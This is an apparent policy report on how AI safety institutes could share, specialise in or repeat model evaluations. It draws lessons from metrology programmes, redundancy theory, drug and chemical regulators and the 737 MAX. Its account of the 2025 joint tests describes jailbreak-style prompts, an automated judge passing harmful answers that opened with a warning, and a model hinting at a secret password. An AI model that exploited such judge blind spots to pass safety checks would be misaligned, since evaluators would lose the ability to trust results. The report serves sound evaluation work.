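In the first stage of each call, anyone can suggest a research topic. EURAMET then publishes a selection of these topics, and groups of institutes, universities and firms compete to work on them. No central body assigns specialities, but an institute that is good at measuring hydrogen, for example, tends to end up in hydrogen projects because other groups want it as a partner.

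One such project worked on the gauges that makers of computer chips and solar cells need to measure very high vacuums. Readings from existing gauges could be wrong by 10–20%, even when the gauges came from the same manufacturer. The partners designed a stable gauge with an uncertainty of 1–3%, and firms now sell gauges based on the work. AI safety institutes could hope that joint work on methods will likewise produce tools that give the same result whoever uses them.

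#### Did it reduce duplication?

The fullest recent assessment is in the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), which relies on a study by outside consultants. It reports that, without the joint programmes, countries would fragment their research and duplicate one another's efforts. This is plausible, since the institutes now meet to agree on research agendas. But the claim comes from the partnership itself, whose funding depends on it, and the Commission gives no count of duplicate projects before or after the programmes began.

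The Commission reports that EMPIR coordinated or influenced 52% of Europe's spending on metrology research, against a target of at least half, but this figure also needs care. According to an annex, EURAMET calculated it by dividing the programme's whole budget, including the EU's half, by the participating countries' national research budgets. Governments committed 23% of those national budgets to joint projects.

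About three-quarters of the nationally funded research at Europe's measurement institutes stayed outside their joint programme. Among the countries with reliable figures, Sweden committed the smallest share, at 12%, and the Netherlands the largest, at 68%. Germany committed 16% and France 18%. Even with EU money available and years of practice, the larger countries kept most of their research under their own control. A plan for AI safety institutes to pool most of their work would depend on far more trust than the measurement institutes have shown.

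The institutes are still expanding their coordination, and by the end of 2023 they had launched 12 European Metrology Networks. Each network covers a field such as quantum technologies or radiation protection, and the institutes use it to agree on research priorities and share some facilities. The networks are meant to bring out what each institute can add, but it is too early to judge whether they do. The consultants warned that the networks are expensive to start and would probably be at risk without EU funding.

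#### What coordination cost

EURAMET spent about €25 million on running EMPIR up to the end of 2023, while the projects received about €283 million. Running costs were therefore about 9% of project spending, below the one-sixth (about 17%) that would cancel out A and B's gains.

That 9% covers only the central work, such as organising calls and monitoring projects. It excludes the time researchers spent finding partners, writing proposals, attending meetings and filing reports, which Cummings and Kiesler's work suggests is the burden that matters most. EURAMET could give the European Commission no information on this time because it had never asked the people involved, and the Commission has recommended a survey to find out.

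The programmes were also slow to award grants. In EMPIR, an average of 219 days passed between the closing date of a call and the signing of a grant. In the first years of its successor, the average was 258 days, partly because of a late contract. A developer might release several models in that time. This process could support work on test methods, interpretability or standards, but it would be too slow for deciding who tests a model that comes out next month.

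#### What happened to the smallest institutes?

EMPIR aimed to involve every national institute in Europe, but Albania, Cyprus, Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta never took part in a funded project. Luxembourg's institute consisted of one person, who said there was no time even for the training sessions. Malta's had three staff and gave priority to services it could sell. Albania applied for a grant to send a researcher abroad, but the researcher and the hosts did not speak a common language well enough.

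Less developed institutes found it hard to join projects at first, according to the Commission. They were not formally excluded, but they lacked staff and especially money for travel. The organisers responded with training, grants for visits to other institutes, and separate calls for countries still building up their research. ERA-LEARN's *EMPIR* describes these activities as helping to close the gap with more developed institutes. The sources give no figure for how many of the less developed institutes later led a project.

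For a small AI safety institute, an invitation to take part may therefore be worth little without a travel budget and a host willing to train its staff. Kenya's institute is better placed than Luxembourg's was because it has a permanent team. But if a team of a few people joins every working group of the Network, it will have no time for its own tests, so it might do better to join only one.

#### How good is the evidence?

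Independent experts have judged the metrology programmes favourably. In *Interim Evaluation of the European Metrology Research Programme (EMRP)*, Locatelli, Donard and colleagues (2012) praised the programme's management and coordination, although EURAMET had selected projects from only two of its five planned calls by then. According to EuChemS's *Expert evaluation joint programming on metrology research*, a later group endorsed both the EMRP and EMPIR, suggested a larger budget for a successor, and wanted the programmes to open up to a wider range of researchers.

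These endorsements lack a comparison group. Nearly every institute in Europe took part, and an institute with one employee is too different from the German one to show how it would have fared alone. The economic results rely largely on what participants reported. EURAMET surveyed firms that had joined EMRP projects and attributed €353 million of sales to the programme, but some of those firms might have developed the same products without it.

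The counts of finished work are more reliable. EMPIR projects made 2,316 contributions to 624 standards committees and produced nearly 1,700 journal articles by mid-2024. A contribution might be a short comment or most of a draft, so the total is weak evidence of influence. But it does show that research institutes working together can contribute to standards committees on a large scale, which the AI safety institutes have yet to do.

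Participants also use the favourable verdicts to argue for more funding. VTT, which houses Finland's metrology institute, cites them in *Metrology research is a strategic pillar for Europe’s competitiveness and sovereignty* to support continued joint research. Participants supply much of the evidence, evaluators summarise it, and participants then quote the evaluators. The verdicts may still be right, but three favourable reports produced this way are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be.

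### Making the same part twice

China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. They contribute mostly finished parts instead of cash, and several of them make the same parts. The EU took on ten of the large magnets that surround the reactor's chamber, and Japan took on nine, including a spare. The EU and South Korea divided the chamber's nine sections between them.

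A single supplier could have spread the cost of tools and training over the whole order, but the members accepted the extra expense because they wanted the know-how. A government that hopes to build fusion power stations wants its own firms to have made the difficult parts at least once, and they don't get that experience if it pays another country's firms to make them.

ITER is years late and billions of euros over its original budget. Making parts in two places added to the cost, but it doesn't account for all of the delay and overrun. The reactor is also the first of its kind, and its design changed during construction. Because there is no ITER built by a single supplier to compare it with, the overrun can't be used to measure the extra cost of shared manufacturing.

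AI safety institutes have the same motive when they keep a team in a subject that a partner covers better. In the earlier example, the two institutes lost 6 cyber evaluations out of 90 by keeping one such team at B. If the institutes compare results, however, a second test can expose a mistake in the first, a benefit that ITER's members don't get from making a second magnet.

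## When is a second, independent test worth its cost?

A second test won't catch a mistake that both institutes make. If both wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe, governments will be more confident in a wrong answer. The value of repeating a test therefore depends on how often testers are wrong and how often they make the same mistakes.

### The case for overlap

In a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau attacked governments' habit of treating overlap between agencies as waste. He began with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned. The pilot landed safely because other parts of the aircraft could compensate, and Landau thought public agencies needed the same kind of spare capacity.

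Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on a blog about military procurement, quotes Landau's conclusion that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring geometric increases in reliability. If testers make unrelated mistakes and each misses one danger in 5, two testers will both miss one in 25, and three will all miss one in 125.

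Landau also argued that an organisation with the fewest possible parts can't detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes this argument and adds its own example, rocket launches. The American defence department was paying more than $400 million per launch on average, and it learned how high that was only when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

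Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) makes a similar case for government and adds that overlapping agencies may compete and become more efficient. One of its examples is the failed American attempt in 1980 to rescue hostages from Iran. The mission needed six helicopters and the commanders sent eight, but three dropped out. One of the three turned back in a dust cloud that the others also had to cross.

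Spare parts are much less useful when one cause can disable them all. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines when it flew into volcanic ash. Having four engines protects passengers from a fault in one of them, but all four take in the same air. People can also undermine redundancy. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) asks whether redundant agencies are a waste or a hedge, which depends partly on whether each still does its share when it expects another to step in.

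### The rule

Suppose that a model has a dangerous ability. Let $q$ be the probability that a tester misses it, and let $r$ be the correlation between two testers' errors. If $r$ is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if $r$ is 1, they always miss the same things. The probability that both miss the ability is:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + r\,q(1-q)$$

The first term is the answer for unrelated errors, and the second is the extra risk from shared ones. A single tester misses the ability with probability $q$, so adding a second tester cuts the chance of a miss by:

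$$q - q^2 - r\,q(1-q) = q(1-q)(1-r)$$

With $q = 0.2$, the results are:

| Correlation of errors ($r$) | Chance that both miss | Cut from the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.184 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The second team could have tested a different danger instead. If nobody has tested for that danger, governments are certain to miss it, and a first test cuts the chance of a miss from 1 to 0.2. That is a gain of 0.8, which is five times the gain from a repeat with unrelated errors and ten times the gain when $r$ is 0.5. In general, the repeat is the better choice only if the danger already tested matters more than this many times as much as the untested one:

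$$\frac{1-q}{q(1-q)(1-r)} = \frac{1}{q(1-r)}$$

Here, how much a danger "matters" is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, multiplied by the harm that would result if everyone missed it.

We can now decide the earlier case, in which two institutes have one team each and two weeks before a release. If they consider hacking and biological weapons equally likely and equally serious, each should test for a different one. Repeating the hacking test would make sense only if hacking mattered at least five times as much as biological weapons.

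A repeat test may cost less than a first test because somebody has already written the tasks. If it costs a fraction $c$ of a first test, the threshold becomes $c/(q(1-r))$. A repeat at a fifth of the price therefore breaks even if the two dangers matter equally and the errors are unrelated.

The institutes can also wait for the first result and repeat the test only if it finds nothing. Suppose they initially thought the model had a 50% chance of having each ability. If the first test finds nothing, the chance for the tested ability is still about 17%, and an independent second test would catch most of those cases. This lowers the threshold from five to three. For an ability that was unlikely from the start, waiting makes little difference and the threshold stays close to five.

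Specialisation can improve reliability as well as output, because practice can make an institute better at finding dangers. If two generalist institutes each miss 20% of hacking dangers, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 12%. An institute that specialises in hacking and misses only 10% does better alone.

Few dangers are really untested, because developers test their own models. This lowers the value of an institute's first test below 0.8, but it also lowers the value of a repeat. If all the errors are unrelated, an institute's test after the developer's cuts the chance of a miss by 0.16, and another institute's repeat cuts it by 0.032, so the first institute's test is still worth five times as much as the repeat.

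### False alarms

A second test can also do harm, because testers can report a danger that isn't there, and more testers mean more chances to do so. The political scientist Larry Heimann made this point in the 1990s when he studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. If several offices must all approve a launch, the agency is less likely to launch an unsafe shuttle but more likely to hold back a safe one.

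Any government that orders two tests must decide what to do when the results differ. Suppose that each tester misses a real danger 20% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe model 10% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Use one tester | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Use two and act if either raises an alarm | 0.04 | 0.19 |
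| Use two and act only if both do | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Use two, and a third to settle disagreements | 0.10 | 0.03 |

A government that acts only when both testers agree misses more dangers than it would with one tester, so if it mostly fears misses, it is better off without the second test. Calling in a third tester when the first two disagree reduces both misses and false alarms, and the third would be needed in only 32% of cases where the danger is real and 18% of cases where it isn't.

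For tests of what a model can do, the second rule in the table is usually best. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, even if it failed another institute's test. A failure is much weaker evidence, because a better prompt or more attempts might have worked. A model may occasionally succeed through a fault in the test, so somebody should check how it did it. False alarms are more of a problem when people have to judge whether an answer was harmful.

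### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

Software engineers once hoped to make programs reliable in the way von Neumann had suggested. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether the teams' mistakes were unrelated.

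Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the answers with those of an older, thoroughly tested program.

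Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software blog The Shape of Code. They actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

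The overlap varied widely between pairs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine failed on all of them, which makes $r$ about 0.59 for that pair. Another Irvine program failed on 260 inputs, but never on the same input as any Virginia program. An institute choosing a partner to check its work should therefore consider which mistakes the partner makes, as well as how many.

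Students who worked far apart still made the same mistakes, because the mistakes came from the problem itself. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson thought their specification was clear and that some parts of the task were hard for everyone. Even the student with the most experience of similar systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

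Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson called some of the criticism inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had studied one small problem and concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it never works.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used models from several companies and three programming languages, and obtained 48 programs that passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs made the same geometrical error, computing the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

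Ron and colleagues still found voting useful. On average, single programs failed 387 times, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173. Voting did little about the mistake that many of the other programs shared, so the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

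A second test is therefore likely to help more when institutes are worried about one bad tester than about a hard problem. Two institutes that use the same AI model to write or score their tests will probably share some of its mistakes, and switching to another company's model may not remove them.

### Seventy teams and two detectors

Testers can also disagree when they have the same data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues sent 70 research teams the same brain scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles, and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way, and on average about 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority on a hypothesis.

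Anyone who had hired only one of those teams would have received a clear answer, with no hint that other teams would dispute it. The study can't establish which teams were right, so the 20% isn't an error rate. But the finding is a good reason to consider a cheap kind of repeat, in which two institutes exchange the full records of a test and analyse them separately. They would learn how much the conclusion depended on the analyst without running the model again. They wouldn't find any mistake in the test itself, because both analyses would use the same records.

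CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, paid for two general-purpose detectors at its Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, which look for much the same things. Separate teams designed them with different magnet arrangements and energy-measuring materials, so a design fault in one was unlikely to recur in the other. In July 2012 both teams announced finding what turned out to be the Higgs boson. No other working collider could have repeated the measurement, so without a second detector there would have been no proper check.

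The rule helps to explain why this was worth the money. The question mattered far more than most others the second team could have studied, and the detectors' different designs kept $r$ low. Having two detectors still didn't prevent every false alarm. In December 2015 both teams reported a small excess of photon pairs at about the same energy, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about a possible new particle. The excess disappeared when more data arrived in 2016. Separate instruments can record similar chance fluctuations at the same time, and collecting more data is the way to detect this.

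### What the repeated tests found in 2025

The Network's joint tests in 2025 are the best evidence on how AI testers make mistakes, because the members set out to study their own methods. The February language tests were based on nearly 700 English prompts, which covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. An AI model scored each answer as acceptable or unacceptable before the institutes' reviewers did.

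On average, people accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, especially against attempts to trick the models, although both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages. The automated judge's error rate was more useful to other testers than these results.

Vij and colleagues report that people and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. These overall rates understate how often the judge missed unacceptable answers, because most answers were harmless and easy to score. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, people found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the judge passed 40 of them. It also passed 19 of the second model's 30 unacceptable answers. In the terms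 of the rule, $q$ was about 0.5 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, and there were no false alarms, since the judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted.

The judge often rated an answer as safe if it began with a warning, even when harmful instructions followed. In a French test, a model that was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret refused to reveal it, but added that the password was not "Delta012". The judge marked the secret as kept. A second institute using the same judge would probably have made the same mistake.

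Human reviewers were also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly on several answers, and reviewers sometimes changed their own verdicts on a second look. French and English reviewers reached opposite conclusions about two answers with similar content, because they differed on how much detail made an answer usable. In Farsi and Telugu, only one person scored the answers.

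The reviewers in February could also see the judge's verdict, and the Japanese team recommended hiding it in future. If reviewers tend to follow the judge when they are unsure, they will repeat some of its errors and agree with it more often than they would have independently.

In July, the organisers kept the verdicts on a separate sheet. This time the models acted as agents, using simulated tools to carry out 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and two AI judges scored them. Seah and colleagues found that one judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Hiding the verdicts may have contributed to the increase in disagreement, but the models and tasks had also changed, and a long series of actions is harder to judge than a single answer.

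The two judges sometimes erred in opposite directions. In the Farsi tests for leaks of sensitive information, one was mostly too lenient, while the other was more often too strict. This difference is useful because the judges' disagreements help identify answers that a person should review.

Native speakers also noticed things that the pass rates alone would not have shown. In some Farsi tests, both models appeared harder to attack than in English. The Canadian reviewers concluded that the models failed to finish the harmful task because they were worse at using tools in Farsi. The reviewers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as the models become more capable.

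#### How much did the settings matter?

In the July hacking tests, most of the settings the three institutes varied made little difference. Changing the wording of the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on success. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes.

The testers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15. As they did, one model's average score on one set of challenges fell by about 39%, while the other model's results barely changed. South Korea varied the temperature of a different model in the fraud and leak tests and found no significant effect. So an institute can't infer from tests of one model that a setting won't affect another model's results.

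The number of attempts mattered more. On the easier set of 79 challenges, one model succeeded in some but not all of its ten attempts at 45 challenges, and the other model did so at 39. A tester who tried each challenge only once could easily have missed an ability the model had. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so the cheapest way to reduce $q$ is often for the first institute to try again before anyone asks a second institute to help.

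### One tool, one error

In the hacking tests, the British institute suggested code to convert each model's messages and actions into the standard form used by Inspect, its free testing software. Without a standard form, the three institutes that ran the tests could have spent weeks working out whether a difference in scores came from the model or from their software. But if the shared code had garbled one model's commands, that model would have failed in Britain, Australia and Brussels, and the matching results would have seemed to confirm each other.

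That example is hypothetical, but the shared challenges did contain faults. One challenge required a file from the internet that the test environment couldn't reach, and both models failed it on all ten attempts. The instructions for another gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Searches of the records found signs of problems like these in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, although a better model might have worked around many of them.

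Repeating those challenges in another country would have reproduced their faults, which the testers found by reading what the models had done. Translations can spread errors too. The Telugu reviewers noted that some prompts had been translated from Japanese to English and then to Telugu, so any mistake in the first translation carried over to the second.

Having many participants in a test doesn't guarantee that its results get checked either. In their detailed results, Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt the model they call E, but their list of key findings names Model F instead. Nine members took part in the exercise, yet the contradiction remained in the published report.

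A sensible compromise would be for the institutes to run most tests in Inspect and repeat a small sample with different software. They could be more confident in the rest of their results if the scores matched, and would have found a fault in at least one of the tools if they didn't. Having every institute write its own software for everything would be expensive and make many results impossible to compare. Even CERN's two detector teams use the same software, Geant4, to simulate how particles pass through their equipment.

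Hardware engineers deliberately make their spare parts different. They look for causes that could disable all the parts at once and change the design. Knight and Leveson recommended something similar for programmers. Before two institutes repeat a test, they could list everything they share, such as the tasks, translations, software, AI judge and outside experts, and then decide which to change. Changing the one most likely to be wrong will usually achieve more than having another country run the same test.

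### Biology, hacking and languages

The right amount of repetition depends on the kind of test. The figures below are rough guesses, except the 0.5 for languages, which is close to the judge's record on the Japanese answers. The last column, $c/(q(1-r))$, shows how many times as important the tested danger must be as another danger for repeating its test to be more useful than testing the other for the first time.

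| Second test | Chance of a miss ($q$) | Correlation ($r$) | Relative cost ($c$) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, with new questions | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Hacking, with the same tasks and software | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Hacking, with new tasks and software | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 7.1 |
| Languages, with a second person reading the same answers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

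For biological weapons, a threshold of about four is easy to reach. Most governments would consider help with a pandemic pathogen far more than four times as serious as help with a phishing email, even after allowing for how unlikely it is. Secrecy makes a repeat expensive, because the second institute needs its own biologists and security clearances. It may also have to write its own questions, though new questions make shared errors less likely. The two institutes also need a private way to compare their conclusions, or they will learn nothing from the second test.

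For **hacking**, the cheap repeat and the expensive one have similar thresholds, but the cheap one's threshold depends heavily on $r$, which nobody knows. That threshold doubles to 10 if $r$ is 0.9 instead of 0.8. A second institute that uses the same tasks should therefore change whatever is most likely to have held the model back, such as the temperature or the instructions, or give the model tools it didn't have the first time.

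**Language tests** are cheap to check again because the model has already produced the answers, and a second native speaker only has to read a sample. The automated judge misses so much that this check is worthwhile even for a danger that matters much less than the alternative. The second speaker should not see the earlier verdicts. Because safeguards vary between languages, a new test in another language should count as a first test of a new danger rather than a repeat.

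A trial with planted weaknesses, like the one proposed for judging specialities, could improve all of these decisions by giving better estimates of $r$. Suppose that two institutes each look for the same 20 planted weaknesses and each miss four. They should have about one miss in common if their errors are unrelated, and two or three if $r$ is 0.5. But with only 20 weaknesses, unrelated errors would still produce at least two shared misses about one time in six, so the institutes would need to repeat the trial on several models before relying on the result.

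## When can one institute rely on another's results?

Specialisation saves effort only if institutes receive one another's results and trust them enough not to repeat the tests. In the earlier example, B left the hacking work to A. If B came to doubt A's results, it would struggle to check them. Each of B's ten teams can complete only 2 cyber evaluations a year, so repeating even 20 of A's 90 would occupy all ten teams for a year and stop B's work on languages.

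Regulators of chemicals, medicines and aircraft have dealt with this question for decades. Many use **mutual recognition**, an agreement to accept a partner's test result without repeating the test. Some agreements cover only the data, so each country still draws its own conclusions. Others cover the conclusions too, which saves more work but requires more trust.

### One chemical test for 45 countries

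The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has required its members to accept one another's chemical safety data since its 1981 *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data*. Seven non-members now follow the rule too, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*.

Suppose a laboratory in South Korea tests a new pesticide on rats. It has to use one of the OECD's more than 160 agreed methods and follow rules called Good Laboratory Practice. These cover how a laboratory plans, records and stores a study, and they require quality inspectors who did not take part in it. If the laboratory does all this, France must accept the data. But France can still ban the pesticide, because each country interprets the results for itself and decides which tests a product needs.

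A country's data get this treatment only if the country inspects its laboratories and audits their studies, a condition that the OECD added in 1989, according to the Government of Canada. Foreign experts check the inspectors. OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* reports that each national inspection programme has an on-site evaluation every ten years. Evaluators visited seven programmes in 2022, including India's and Argentina's. A government can also ask another country to inspect a site where part of a study took place, and OECD (2000) gives guidance on how to do so.

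OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimated that its chemicals programme saves about €309 million a year, after costs. Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the savings. Companies were introducing 11 new pesticides a year, each of which cost €21.5 million to test, and selling them in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. The OECD assumed that, without the agreement, each region after the first would reject 35% of the data and want those tests repeated:

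$$11 \times €21.5\text{ million} \times 2.5 \times 0.35 \approx €207\text{ million}$$

The 35% is the weak point because it comes from a survey of manufacturers, who benefit from the system, and because nobody can observe how strict governments would have been without it. The OECD considers its assumption conservative, but if the true figure were 10%, the saving on pesticides would be about €59 million. Still, the programme costs governments and the OECD only about €8 million a year, so it would pay for itself even if the estimated savings were ten times too high.

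Countries can rely on each other's tests more easily for chemicals than for AI models. A pesticide is the same substance in Seoul and Paris, and a good method for testing it on rats stays useful for years. But a developer can update an AI model the week after an institute tests it, and a hard test may become too easy within months.

### Dividing up a drug application

The Access Consortium links the medicines regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain. A company sends the same application to at least two of them, and they divide the review. Under the consortium's *Operational Procedures* (2021), one agency might assess how the company makes the drug, another the animal and laboratory studies, and a third the clinical trials.

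Each agency has 90 days to assess its part. The others then spend 25 days reviewing its report, and they can go back to the company's data or do extra analysis if their own rules require it. The agencies send the company a combined list of questions, assess the answers and review one another's work again. Each agency then makes its own decision, so a refusal in Canada doesn't bind Switzerland.

Two AI safety institutes could divide the testing of a new model, with one testing for hacking and the other for biological weapons. Each would read the other's records before advising its own government. An institute can find a broken test environment by reading the records, as happened with the July 2025 hacking tests, but it can't find a danger that the testing institute never looked for.

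Sharing the work seems to speed up drug approvals a little. *Industry Perceptions and Experiences with the Access Consortium* (Geraci, Smith et al., 2024) reports that the agencies had approved 25 shared applications by June 2023. At all four agencies with data, the typical shared application went through faster than new drugs in general. However, companies choose which drugs to enter, and they may choose the simpler ones. In Switzerland, shared applications took 395 days in 2025, compared with 413 days for new drugs overall, according to Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026). Neither source counts the hours of expert work the regulators saved, which would matter more to an AI safety institute than waiting time.

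The scheme has also stayed fairly small. *New Active Substance Work-Sharing Initiative*, from Australia's medicines regulator (the TGA), lists 40 shared approvals up to the start of 2025, counting new uses of existing drugs. The yearly number peaked at 10 in 2021 and was 7 in 2024. In 2022, Geraci and colleagues surveyed 67 company branches that had never taken part. Of these, 39% worried that the agencies would reach different decisions, and 37% thought the process was too complicated to manage.

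The European Union goes further by making a single decision that covers every member country. A committee of national experts at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) picks one member as **rapporteur**, to lead the assessment, and another as **co-rapporteur**. Each draws on a team from a national regulator. Normally, the second team assesses the application too, so the EU deliberately duplicates some work to spare the other countries from doing their own assessments. The rest of the committee questions both teams and votes, and the European Commission then grants or refuses the licence.

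It is hard to tell how much the second team adds. According to Swissmedic, the EMA took an average of 448 days per new drug in 2025, but that includes the time companies spent answering questions. Better evidence may come from a two-year trial that began in March 2025. EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* says that a single rapporteur now handles some of the simpler applications for biosimilars, which are near-copies of existing biological medicines. The EMA chose sensible cases, because a second check adds least when the first is unlikely to be wrong.

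### How often do Europe and America agree?

If two regulators nearly always reach the same conclusion, each would lose little by relying on the other. In *A comparison of EMA and FDA decisions for new drug marketing applications* (2019), Kashoki and colleagues, officials from both agencies, examined 107 applications that the EMA and the American regulator, the FDA, had both decided between 2014 and 2016. The agencies agreed on 91–98% of them.

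The range seems to come from companies' second attempts at approval. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, the agencies at first disagreed on nine drugs. After companies resubmitted or appealed, the agencies disagreed on only two, both approved in Europe but not in the United States. One was ataluren, for a muscle-wasting disease. The EU ended its licence in 2025 because later studies had not confirmed that it worked, so at least one of the two disagreements was useful.

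The agencies most often disagreed about whether a drug was effective, sometimes after reading the same data. EMA adds that companies tended to apply in America first, so European reviewers often saw extra trials or longer follow-up. AI safety institutes should expect the same problem when one tests an early version of a model and another tests the finished product.

An agreement rate above 90% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most drugs are approved. If each agency approved 90% of applications and their decisions were unrelated, they would still agree 82% of the time. *New drug submissions in Canada* looked instead at drugs that the Canadian regulator had rejected or whose makers had withdrawn their applications. The EMA had also reviewed ten of these drugs and approved six. The two regulators had considered the same information in five of the ten cases, and the outcomes still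 differed in two of those five. Ten drugs are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that regulators agree much less about hard cases than about easy ones.

Regulators don't save time just by reaching the same decision. *FDA first to global follow-on* compared fast-tracked American approvals of cancer drugs with later decisions elsewhere. Australia's regulator matched the American decision in every respect in 5 of 18 cases, but it took a median of 394 days to decide those cases and 382 days for the rest. To gain from a partner's work, a regulator has to skip or shorten some of its own, and it takes on risk only when it does so.

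### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have relied on each other's results to avoid repeating much of the work of certifying aircraft. The country where an aircraft is designed certifies it, and others then "validate" the certificate, usually by examining new or unusual features and accepting the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it the same month.

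The aircraft had new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It later extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail much further, but MCAS still relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crew lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

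The FAA then set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which its own experts and NASA's worked with nine other aviation authorities, including those of the EU, China, Brazil and Indonesia. In October 2019, the reviewers reported that Boeing had never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents, and had scattered information about the changes to it among many documents. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, and the reviewers saw signs that Boeing had put some of those employees under undue pressure.

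Foreign authorities had therefore relied on the FAA, and the FAA had relied on Boeing. For MCAS, the approvals from a dozen governments rested mostly on Boeing's own analysis rather than on separate checks.

A full European review might not have found the fault, because Europeans would have read the same scattered documents. Brazil's regulator looked closely enough to include MCAS among the differences that pilots had to learn about, and it still approved the aircraft. The 737 MAX is also one failure among a great many successful validations. But regulators evidently thought they had relied on the FAA too much. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and Europe did so a day later, both before the United States.

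Foreign regulators stopped treating American approval as sufficient. The FAA cleared a redesigned 737 MAX in November 2020. EASA waited until January 2021, after its own investigation and test flights, and set some conditions that the FAA had not. Canada also ran its own test flights, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the aircraft again until 2023. EASA announced that it would examine American designs more closely from then on. In the United States, a December 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about software like MCAS and tightens the FAA's control over company employees who certify on its behalf.

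### What can AI safety institutes share?

Chemicals regulators can trace a study back to the laboratory's original records. AI safety institutes would often struggle to give their partners the same access. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes that the British and American institutes ask whether information contains a company's secrets and whether, if leaked, it could help somebody build more powerful AI or threaten national security. The institutes should share the information if both answers are no, and keep it from the Network for now if either is yes. They should decide unclear cases individually.

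| Who should receive it | Kind of information |
|---|---|
| The whole Network | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research; forecasts of risk; detailed test methods; test results, once the model is on sale |
| A few trusted allies at most | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; model weights and other company secrets; reports of cyberattacks on developers |

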